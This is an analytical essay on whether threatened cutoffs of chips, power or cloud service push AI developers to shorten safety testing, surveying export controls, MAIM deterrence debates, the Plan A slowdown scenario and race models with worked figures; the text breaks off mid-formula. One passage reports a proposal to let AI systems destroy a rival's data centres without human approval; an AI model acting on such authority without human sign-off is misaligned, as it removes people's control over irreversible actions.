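# Do threatened supply cutoffs lead AI developers to cut corners on safety?

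## What the claim says and what would have to be true

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips in large data centres. Most of them make neither the chips nor the electricity, and many rent the data centres too, so a supplier or a government can delay their work by withholding something it controls. One worry is that the threat of a cutoff could itself lead a developer to skip safety tests so that it can finish before it loses its supply.

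Suppose a developer plans to release its next model in fifteen months. The chips it has ordered will arrive over the next nine months, training will then take four months, and testing another two. The developer then learns that chip deliveries will probably stop in a year. This is a threatened cutoff, meaning a credible prospect that a developer will lose chips, power, cloud service or another input it cannot soon replace. In this invented example, the developer has no obvious reason to shorten its tests, because its last chip arrives three months before deliveries stop and the chips will keep working afterwards. It might have a reason if the numbers or the kind of supply were different.

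### What a developer needs and who can withhold it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs to AI as data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these to withhold. Anyone who gets hold of a dataset or an algorithm can copy it, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to ship, and a few companies dominate key steps in designing and making chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also counts the data centres and electricity that run the chips as compute.

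Governments restrict chip sales through export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of goods to foreign buyers. Chip companies can also set their own terms. The chip designer Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). Grid operators and their regulators set the terms on which data centres may draw power. Modern Action's *FERC ordered reliability rules for data centers and other large computing loads* (2026) reports that US regulators have demanded new standards for such sites by the end of December 2026.

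Even a customer can threaten a developer's compute. In February 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with the company. Anthropic trains and hosts its models with cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the move "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" (Defense One, 2026).

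Safety work covers evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests, safety research, and outside review. Research on how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend is continuous. Testers can try early versions of a model during training, but the tests that inform the decision to release it need a nearly finished model, so they happen mostly just before launch. Cutting corners means omitting, shortening or weakening any of this work to finish sooner.

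Much of this work also needs chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes safety research as competing for them with serving customers and building more capable models. A developer short of chips may therefore do less safety research even when nobody is in a hurry, and an observer could easily mistake that for rushing.

### Three links

For a threatened cutoff to make a developer cut corners on safety, three things have to happen in turn. First, the threat must shorten the developer's planning horizon, the period over which it expects to be able to act and for which it plans (the horizon link). Second, the shorter horizon must change the developer's schedule (the schedule link). Third, the changed schedule must reduce safety work (the safety link).

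The horizon link fails if the developer does not believe the threat or expects the supply to come back. US chip policy has given developers some reason for both. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recounts how the Trump administration scrapped one set of controls in May 2025 and relaxed others while Congress pushed to tighten them, which left companies and allies in the supply chain deeply unsure about short- and mid-term decisions. This kind of uncertainty does not necessarily shorten a developer's planning horizon.

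We can still quantify a threat that has no fixed date. The cutoff hazard, h, is the chance per month that the supply ends, given that it has not ended yet. If h is 6 percent every month, the supply has a 48 percent chance of lasting twelve months and a 40 percent chance of lasting the fifteen months that the developer in the example needs. If the supply were instead known to end at twelve months, the developer would have to finish by then. Under a constant hazard it has no fixed deadline, but each month it saves slightly improves its chance of finishing before the cutoff.

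A threatened cutoff gives a developer reason to hurry only if it would miss the cutoff at its current pace but could beat it by working faster. If the cutoff is twelve months away, a developer that will finish in six has no need to hurry. One whose goal is five years away gains little by hurrying, because no plausible effort would let it finish in time, and it would do better to protect its supply.

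The claim also assumes that a developer that wants to save time would cut safety work, which is perhaps the easiest assumption to overlook. The developer could instead train a smaller model, drop a product feature, or start before all the chips have arrived. Safety tests are tempting to trim because they come last and customers may not notice at launch that anything is missing. But a developer that fears losing its chip supply is mainly short of computing time, and tests before release usually need far less of it than training does. Safety research that uses the same chips for months seems more likely to be cut.

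The claim also requires that the developer would have done more safety work without the threat, and a poor safety record cannot establish that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the summer 2025 grades that an independent index gave companies for their preparations against extreme risks. Zhipu and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that US controls bar from buying the best chips, got an F. But so did Meta and xAI, which faced no such controls on buying from Nvidia. To learn about a threat's effect, one needs to compare the same developer's practice before and after the threat, or compare it with that of a similar developer that did not face one.

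### Three clocks

People use "deadline" for three different dates. The supply clock runs to the date a supply ends, the rival clock to the date a competitor may finish first, and the launch clock to a date the developer has set for itself, perhaps for a product event or investors.

These deadlines differ in who can move them and in what happens when they pass. A company can postpone its own launch, with some embarrassment or lost sales. It usually does not know its rival's launch date, and speeding up may bring that date closer, since the rival can speed up too. If the rival wins, the developer still has its chips and can carry on in second place. If supply is cut off, the developer loses some or all of what it needs to continue, even if no rival has won. However, the supplier or government making the threat may be willing to negotiate.

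Most of the existing evidence concerns pressure from rivals and launch deadlines rather than from threatened supply cutoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged behind their opponent tended more towards unsafe development, and that they also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that fear of a rival's decisive lead could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and Grey and Segerie likewise blame race dynamics for pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing. Race models also start from rivalry, with competitors choosing between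 speed and safety as they pursue a prize. In one model that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys, the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe.

Applying these findings to supply threats is an extrapolation, though it may prove right, since time is short in both cases. A supply threat also usually increases the time pressure from rivals, which makes the two pressures hard to separate. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI normally leaves six months between major releases. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects that interval to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and competitors with secure supplies would meanwhile pull ahead. If Moonshot brought a release forward now, the date alone would not show whether it feared losing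 its computing or falling behind. A better test would compare two developers under equal pressure from rivals, where only one expects to lose its supply.

### Stopped deliveries and stopped operation

A developer whose chip deliveries stop still has the chips it has installed, so it can finish its current training run and continue testing and serving customers. It falls behind over time because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, companies have to keep buying new generations of chips to stay competitive. If a developer instead loses its electricity or cloud account, training, testing and customer service all stop immediately unless it has somewhere else to run them.

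Suppose the developer in the example rents its chips and will lose access to them in month twelve. Its plan is now three months too long. Dropping both months of testing would not be enough, because training alone runs into month thirteen. The developer has to start earlier, train a smaller model or find another month of machine time elsewhere, and then it may not need to cut testing at all. It could copy the finished model to other machines and test it there, on fewer chips than it needed for training. It could also panic and do all of the work badly. The arithmetic shows only that an early cutoff puts pressure on the whole schedule, and that safety work is one of several places where the developer can save time.

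The two kinds of cutoff also leave the developer with different fallback values, meaning what it still has if the supply ends before it reaches its goal. A developer that gets no new deliveries but has a working data centre may have quite a good fallback, so it can let the cutoff date pass before reaching its goal. A company that has lost its only cloud provider may have little left beyond its staff and a copy of an unfinished model.

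Some real threats combine the loss of machines already in use with the loss of future deliveries. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule that aligns protections on remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of US technology (BIS, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Chinese tenant stands to lose machines it is using today, and the data centre's owner stands to lose deliveries.

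### What else a threatened developer might do

Rushing is one of several ways a developer might respond to a threatened cutoff. A developer that rushes moves a training run or launch to an earlier date, or keeps the date while other things slip, and does less safety work than it had planned before the threat. Several other responses also produce a burst of unusual activity.

| Response | What an outsider would see | What sets it apart from rushing |
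|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Orders and deliveries jump before the cutoff date | Training and release dates stay where they were |
| Finding substitutes | Engineers adapt models to other chips, or the company rents elsewhere | The switch takes time, so releases tend to slip |
| Complying | The company gives up the conduct or the customers behind the threat | The threat recedes and the old schedule stands |
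| Bargaining | Lobbying, offers, lawsuits | The effort goes into moving the date |
| Slowing down | Longer gaps between releases | Safety work on each model holds steady or grows |

The signs are seldom this clear. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent in the quarter from July to September 2026, to 50.5 billion yuan. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, attributes the increase to building AI infrastructure at a time when the company's cloud revenue was growing fast. To tell whether it was stockpiling, one would need to know when Alibaba ordered which chips, and whether it had meant to order them later.

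Substitution is better documented. According to CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that DeepSeek has run the later stages of training for a very large model on about 1,000 Huawei chips. A developer can also find ways to need less hardware, and Chatham House credits DeepSeek with doing so through better memory management and synthetic data. Research cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) identifies circumventing the rules as another response. A developer can do all of this without rushing, but it takes engineers, and a company that moves them from safety work to adapting its software for new chips will do less safety work for a reason that has little to do with its planning horizon.

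Complying and bargaining address the threat itself. Huxiu reports that Moonshot gave up a lease on Nvidia chips in Indonesia worth $150 million, which looks like compliance, although Moonshot may have had no choice. CFR notes that Anthropic announced it would challenge the Pentagon's demand in court. A company that expects to win such a case has no reason to shorten its planning horizon, so the horizon link fails at the start.

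Slowing down is the response that outsiders most easily misread, because a company can be late and still careless, or late because it has lost the means to release on time. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed the date. In a report carried by The Business Times, one person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to US companies' increasingly effective measures against distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The person also said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing and much smaller model. These release dates don't show whether Z.AI tested either model more or less than it had intended.

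## What strategists argue about threats to an AI project's supply

Since early 2025, strategists have argued about whether a government's AI project would hold back or hurry if another government threatened to sabotage it for going too far. This threat is harsher than a stopped chip order. It involves mostly states rather than companies, and their weapons range from hacking to missiles. But the project could lose its chips, electricity and data centres, just as a developer could if its supplier failed.

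### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The argument is that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, might develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Its rivals could not rely on its promises and would also suffer if it lost control of the system, so they would rather wreck the project than let it finish. If every government understands this, none should begin a project that looks like a bid for dominance.

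The sabotage would escalate from covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply of top AI hardware so easy to disrupt that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or even years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers.

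Unlike the chip cutoff in the fifteen-month example, this threat has no date. The project's own conduct triggers the attack, so a developer that stops short of a recursion keeps its data centres and has no reason to shorten its planning horizon. That is the best argument for expecting restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, which would leave more time for AI safety research. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state determined to race would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods if its rivals aimed their threats at the most dangerous one.

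Such threats work only under demanding conditions. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a global halt to frontier AI, lists seven. The state making the threat needs a red line that it can monitor and communicate clearly, and that its rival cannot get around. It also needs the means and the will to carry out the threat. The damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, adds that states must be able to detect and answer a violation within the "breakout time", the time a rival needs to advance secretly past the permitted level.

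### Can a project outrun the threat?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for the research organisation RAND, contains the most direct claim that such threats reward speed. Mazarr argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could use the superintelligence to prevent the attack, and therefore concludes that threats of sabotage probably won't deter progress.

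Whether a project can escape an attack by reaching superintelligence first depends on how long the rival takes to strike and how long the project takes to get from the red line to superintelligence. Suppose the rival needs four months to notice that the project has crossed the red line, decide what to do and strike, and that cutting corners would make the project 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5). If the careful route takes twelve months, the hasty route takes eight, and the attack comes first either way. If the careful route takes three months, the project escapes without hurrying. Cutting corners makes the difference only if the careful route takes between four and six months.

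Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put a recursion at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. MIRI notes that others find it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. On either view, a project has some reason to cut corners because nobody running it would know how long the rival needs, so every week saved improves the odds a little, much as it does under a constant cutoff hazard. Without that uncertainty it would have little reason to, since a slow recursion would fail and a very fast one would succeed whether or not the project saved time.

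Hendrycks and Khoja quote an earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), as arguing that a state that halts its own AI development loses about as much as one that is attacked, because it loses the programme in both cases. If so, a state does as badly by obeying as by getting caught, and it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that escalating threats would still slow such a state and expose its intentions, and they doubt that any state would press on against them. Their own red line suggests a simpler answer. Under MAIM, a state has to stop short of a recursion but can keep developing AI, so by complying it keeps a large industry that an attack might destroy.

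MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a project. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model after someone tampers with its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued at a slower pace. MIRI admits that this is a limited sample, and players in a game may behave differently from governments. If sabotage only causes delay, the case for restraint is weaker, but so is the case for rushing, because a project that can recover from an attack has less need to finish before one happens.

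Mazarr's position has a similar tension. Mazarr and RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If they are right, there is little threat to escape. Both of Mazarr's claims can hold only if leaders overestimate the threat, which is possible but is a claim about psychology.

Some of the most alarming warnings in this debate concern a rush to attack rather than a rush to build. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each side expects the other to strike and so tries to strike first. The RAND commentary likewise warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A government in this position might bomb a foreign data centre without cutting back on safety testing at home. MIRI comes closer to the question of cutting corners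 when it says that deep uncertainty could fuel "preemptive risk-taking to avoid perceived inevitable doom", but it adds that this uncertainty might instead induce caution.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states to escalate early or by mistake. They attribute the danger to the pursuit of superintelligence in general and think MAIM would reduce it through inspections and agreed steps of escalation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes the preemption argument and also bases it on the prize for winning the race, since the loser would have no credible way to strike back.

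### Hiding and hardening

Critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) predict secrecy and dispersal more explicitly than they predict faster development. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a project could move underground or spread its computing across many sites. They suggest that the US could refuse to accept MAIM, protect its data centres, hide how far its AI has advanced and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. An AI Frontiers article predicts extreme secrecy, intensive counterespionage and perhaps disinformation that makes a project look less advanced than it is.

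A project can also avoid an attack by hiding instead of working faster. In the example above, a project that needs six months can finish before a rival strikes at four months if it delays detection by a little over two months. It would not have to drop any tests to do this, but it would probably get less outside review, because a government that hides a data centre from foreign spies is unlikely to invite many independent testers into it.

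Protection also costs money. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as an advantage of MAIM, because a state that has to harden its data centres has fewer resources for research and development. But safety research draws on the same resources, and they do not say which part of the budget would shrink.

Mazarr recommends many of the measures that Hendrycks and Khoja want to discourage. Mazarr's essay proposes that the US hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure while both countries formally promise not to attack each other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and traces the all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic.

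Each side seems right about a different source of time pressure. A project hardened against attack has less reason to fear losing its supply, so it should feel less pressure to rush before a cutoff. But its rival can then neither observe nor stop it, and may speed up its own work in response.

### Plan A and the threat to destroy compute

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a threat of destruction keeps an AI slowdown in place. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which the US and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* names the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo among the six authors of *AI 2040* and describes the core of the plan as a "verified slowdown".

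Plan A holds back software progress but lets both countries keep building data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that the extra compute lets developers use safer but less compute-efficient methods. The extra compute is also a danger, because it would make a renewed race much faster if the deal failed.

Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls a version of MAIM. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them against China, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country tried to seize the other's machines, the owner would destroy them before leaving. The research organisation Forethought's critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, describes a further safeguard: each country's chips would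 stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of compute in "cold storage", with the sizes of the reserves roughly reflecting the balance of power before the deal.

In ordinary years, this arrangement seems to reduce the pressure to hurry more than it adds to it. A country that keeps the deal keeps its machines, and if the deal fails it still has its reserve, which leaves it better off than a developer that loses everything. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimated chance of about 50 percent that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 0.6 percent a month, a tenth of the risk in the earlier example. At that rate, skipping two months of testing would improve a developer's chance of finishing in time by only about one percentage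 point.

The risk would increase over time, however. Forethought calculates that total compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought uses that estimate to calculate that a breakdown in 2033 would lead to an explosion 25 times faster than without the deal, and one in 2040 about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and a single day in the second. Forethought warns that a party that fears a rival's secret attempt would be tempted to go first.

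The temptation to cut corners on safety comes from the pressure to beat a rival. Forethought's main worry about the threat to destroy compute is that nobody would carry it out. If the US broke the deal, China would have to choose between racing with its data centres intact and destroying American compute but losing its own. Retaliation would also cut China's compute from about half of America's to about a tenth, because the reserves reflect the old balance of power. In later years, the two countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, and with them most of the physical economy. If leaders expect their rival not to carry out the threat, they have little reason to fear losing their compute, which puts the deal in danger.

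A reliable threat could still cause a rush in a crisis. If one country became convinced that the deal would collapse within days, it would still have working data centres, and by the 2030s a few days might be enough to reach superintelligence. Plan A would then have created the one situation in which hurrying helps, where a country working at its normal pace would reach its goal just after the cutoff. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy a violator's data centres without human approval. That would leave less time to rush, but a false alarm alone could then end the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no real decision procedures. Without them, a country would find it harder to tell a passing dispute from a collapse.

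### Would an announced pause or ban set off a rush?

Opponents of a pause usually argue instead that a rival would gain while others hold back. Fortune (2026) reports a long-held belief that pausing AI development would give China an advantage, and the US think tank NIPP argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Neither claim implies that a developer would hurry to finish before a pause begins.

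Others expect trouble when the pause ends, which is Forethought's objection to Plan A. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that a badly managed slowdown could leave the world worse off by letting compute pile up.

On the other side, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, and that racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to identify when self-interest would lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. It cites earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides do best by holding back if each can trust the other to do the same. On that view, a pause that both sides can verify removes the reason to hurry. MIRI is less optimistic in its research agenda, because countries that had settled their security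 fears might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

None of MIRI, Mazarr or Forethought says outright that developers would rush to beat an announced pause or ban. The idea is plausible, but much depends on the timing. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A developer that faced such a ban years before reaching its goal could not hope to finish before it took effect, so it would have more reason to stockpile or hide chips. A pause that begins just before superintelligence, as Plan A's does, would come when developers had working machines and were close to their goal. If they learned of it a year ahead, some might well try to finish before it began.

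Plan A could also encourage countries to stockpile chips before anyone signs. The reserves would reflect each country's position before the deal, so a country that expected an agreement could improve its fallback by buying chips early. An outsider might mistake this for a rush to get ahead. AI Frontiers gives a similar example, in which the US sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concludes that China is surging ahead.

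Export controls on chips give less reason to expect a last-minute rush, because they stop new deliveries but leave installed chips running. The US has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, so how Chinese developers have behaved is better evidence on this point than any of these arguments.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. AI Frontiers treats a transition within minutes, hours or days as a serious possibility. Mazarr expects many small steps, with uneven progress across fields and no single moment that gives one country absolute power. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the US when they wrote. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming lead. Researchers can partly test these views by measuring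 how much each generation of AI shortens the work of building the next one.

The two sides also disagree about how much rivals can see. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily and that security at most labs is lax. AI Frontiers points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior US officials in January 2025 because it owed much of its success to better algorithms. Both claims can be true, since satellite photographs can reveal a data centre without revealing a new training method used there. A useful test would be to check how soon outsiders noticed past training runs whose dates are now public.

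Whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it depends partly on engineering. Data centre operators could learn something about this from ordinary outages and drills by recording how much work they lose and how long they take to resume it elsewhere.

Strategists pay the least attention to the premise that matters most here, that a threatened project would spend less time on safety work. Mazarr argues that a project could gain by arriving early, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats would steer it towards safer methods, but neither essay gives an example of a developer that changed its testing after such a threat.

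## What race models say about time and risk

Race models quantify arguments like Mazarr's. A modeller states what the winner gets, how bad a disaster would be and how much time a developer saves by cutting corners, then works out which choice is best for the developer. None of the main models includes a supplier that might cut a developer off, and "time" means something different in each. The models still show which kinds of time pressure would make a developer accept more risk.

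### A race with no clock

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

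The race has three parameters, the first of which is the number of teams, n. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so a large µ means that skill matters more than taking risks. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since researchers may know their budget and still have little idea how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth e times the safety level. The price is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the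 team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

safety level × e/µ = 1/n, so safety level = µ/(en)

Armstrong and colleagues write this as s = µ/(en), where s stands for safety rather than speed. If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

With five teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity falls by half, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 percent. With only two teams, the safety level is 1 even at full enmity, so there is no chance of disaster.

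In this race, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 67 percent if each of the five teams learns its own capability, and it is about as high if they all learn each other's. A team that finds out it is weak, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks.

The model does not include time. Each team chooses once, with no dates, no rounds and nothing that can run out, so a developer with one year left would make the same choice as one with ten. Armstrong and colleagues remark that in a race that takes some time, teams would gradually lower their precautions in response to each other, but they calculate only where this process ends.

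### How far away the goal is

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled the race as a series of rounds in which two developers compete for a prize, B. A developer that works safely needs W rounds to finish and bears a cost, c, in each. One that cuts corners avoids that cost and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In each round, the two developers share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and they split it if they finish together. A developer that cuts corners throughout has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

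In Han and colleagues' main example, the prize is 10,000, the market is worth 4 per round and precautions cost 1. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize works out at B/W = 100 per round, which dwarfs the other two sums. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and hardly matters. In a short race we can therefore ignore b and c, which leaves these average payoffs per round:

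| | Rival works safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | (1 − p_r) × sB/W | (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) |

Two careful developers do better than two reckless ones if B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s. When the speed gain s is 1.5, this threshold is 0.33.

To model what developers actually choose, Han and colleagues assume a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Working safely spreads through this population if its average payoff is higher than that of cutting corners against a rival equally likely to do either. Adding up each row of the table gives the condition B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold, which is 0.78 at s = 1.5, is the accepted risk in this model, meaning the highest probability of disaster at which a developer still prefers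 cutting corners to working safely.

The two thresholds divide short races into three zones. When the disaster risk is above 0.78, in the "compliance zone", developers work safely without any regulation. Below 0.33, in the "innovation zone", they cut corners and earn more by doing so. Between the two, in the "dilemma zone", they all cut corners but would all earn more if none did. For example, with a disaster risk of 0.6 in a race of 100 rounds, a developer facing a careful rival earns about 60 per round by cutting corners and 50 by working safely. Against a reckless rival, it earns 30 by cutting corners and nothing by working safely. So both cut corners and earn 30 each, although they would earn 50 each if both worked safely. These figures count only the developers' own income, not harm to anyone else.

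Much of the accepted risk comes from the zero in the table. A developer that expects its rival to cut corners gets almost nothing from working safely, so it prefers even a slim chance of the prize. If it were certain that its rival would work safely, it would stop cutting corners once the risk passed 0.67. With five developers instead of two, the accepted risk rises to 0.94, because it is more likely that at least one of them is reckless.

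These figures also depend on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks where a few developers had many rivals and most had few. Far fewer developers cut corners on these networks than when everyone raced everyone. A regular grid, where each developer had the same number of rivals, made almost no difference.

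Han and colleagues' treatment of time is also somewhat questionable. They average payoffs over the rounds a developer takes, so a prize won in 67 rounds counts for about 1.5 times as much as the same prize won in 100. That makes sense if a developer can move on to another race when it finishes. If the prize can be won only once, comparing totals would be more natural. The accepted risk would then be 0.67 for any speed gain above 1, and two reckless developers would never do better than two careful ones. Finishing early would have no value in itself, though finishing first would still matter a great deal. Han and colleagues also leave out the possibility that cutting corners lengthens the race, for instance because a developer has to repair rushed work.

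### What a longer race changes

In a long race the income from each round outweighs the prize. Putting Han and colleagues' numbers into their full formula, with no chance of getting caught, gives the following accepted risk for a developer that must either always work safely or always cut corners:

| Rounds to the goal (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.78 |
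| 100 | 100 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

Making a race 20,000 times shorter raises the accepted risk by only 0.14, and cutting a short race from 100 rounds to 50 hardly changes that risk.

The length of the race matters more when developers can respond to each other. Han and colleagues include a strategy that works safely in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. In a short race this retaliation achieves little, because the reckless developer wins anyway. In a very long race, careful developers who retaliate can withstand reckless rivals once the disaster risk exceeds 0.25. The formula slightly overstates how well they do, because it assumes that a developer that has turned reckless in retaliation runs no risk of disaster itself. In a variant where one developer's disaster ruins both, the threshold is 0.5.

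Long races can even produce too much caution by the model's standard. If the disaster risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers who retaliate keep each other careful even though they would all earn more by cutting corners. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator might then want to encourage risk-taking. But their measure of welfare counts only the developers, so this conclusion is weak grounds for policy.

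W measures a developer's distance from its goal, not the time until its supply ends. A developer that is five years from its goal and will lose its chips next month has a large W, even though it has almost no time left. A threatened cutoff may stop a developer from ever reaching its goal, but it does not bring the goal closer, so it does not push the developer into the short, dangerous race that a small W describes.

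The model also compares separate races of different lengths. Developers follow one strategy throughout each race, so the model cannot show whether a developer becomes less cautious in the last few rounds as time runs out. The developers do not face an uncertain end, whereas participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* played a game with a 20 percent chance of stopping after each round beyond the fifth.

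### Does impatience favour racing?

A developer with a short planning horizon gives less weight to the distant future. Economists express this as a higher discount rate, r, which sets how quickly future profits lose value in today's decisions. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the clearest account of how the discount rate affects a race.

The model's two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances by itself at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

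Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. Under the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, firms that are level with each other and not ahead of safety advance only as fast as safety does. A firm that is behind hurries to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety. If two level firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β until disaster strikes. If they pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but without risk. For every unit of current profit, the two futures are worth:

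racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

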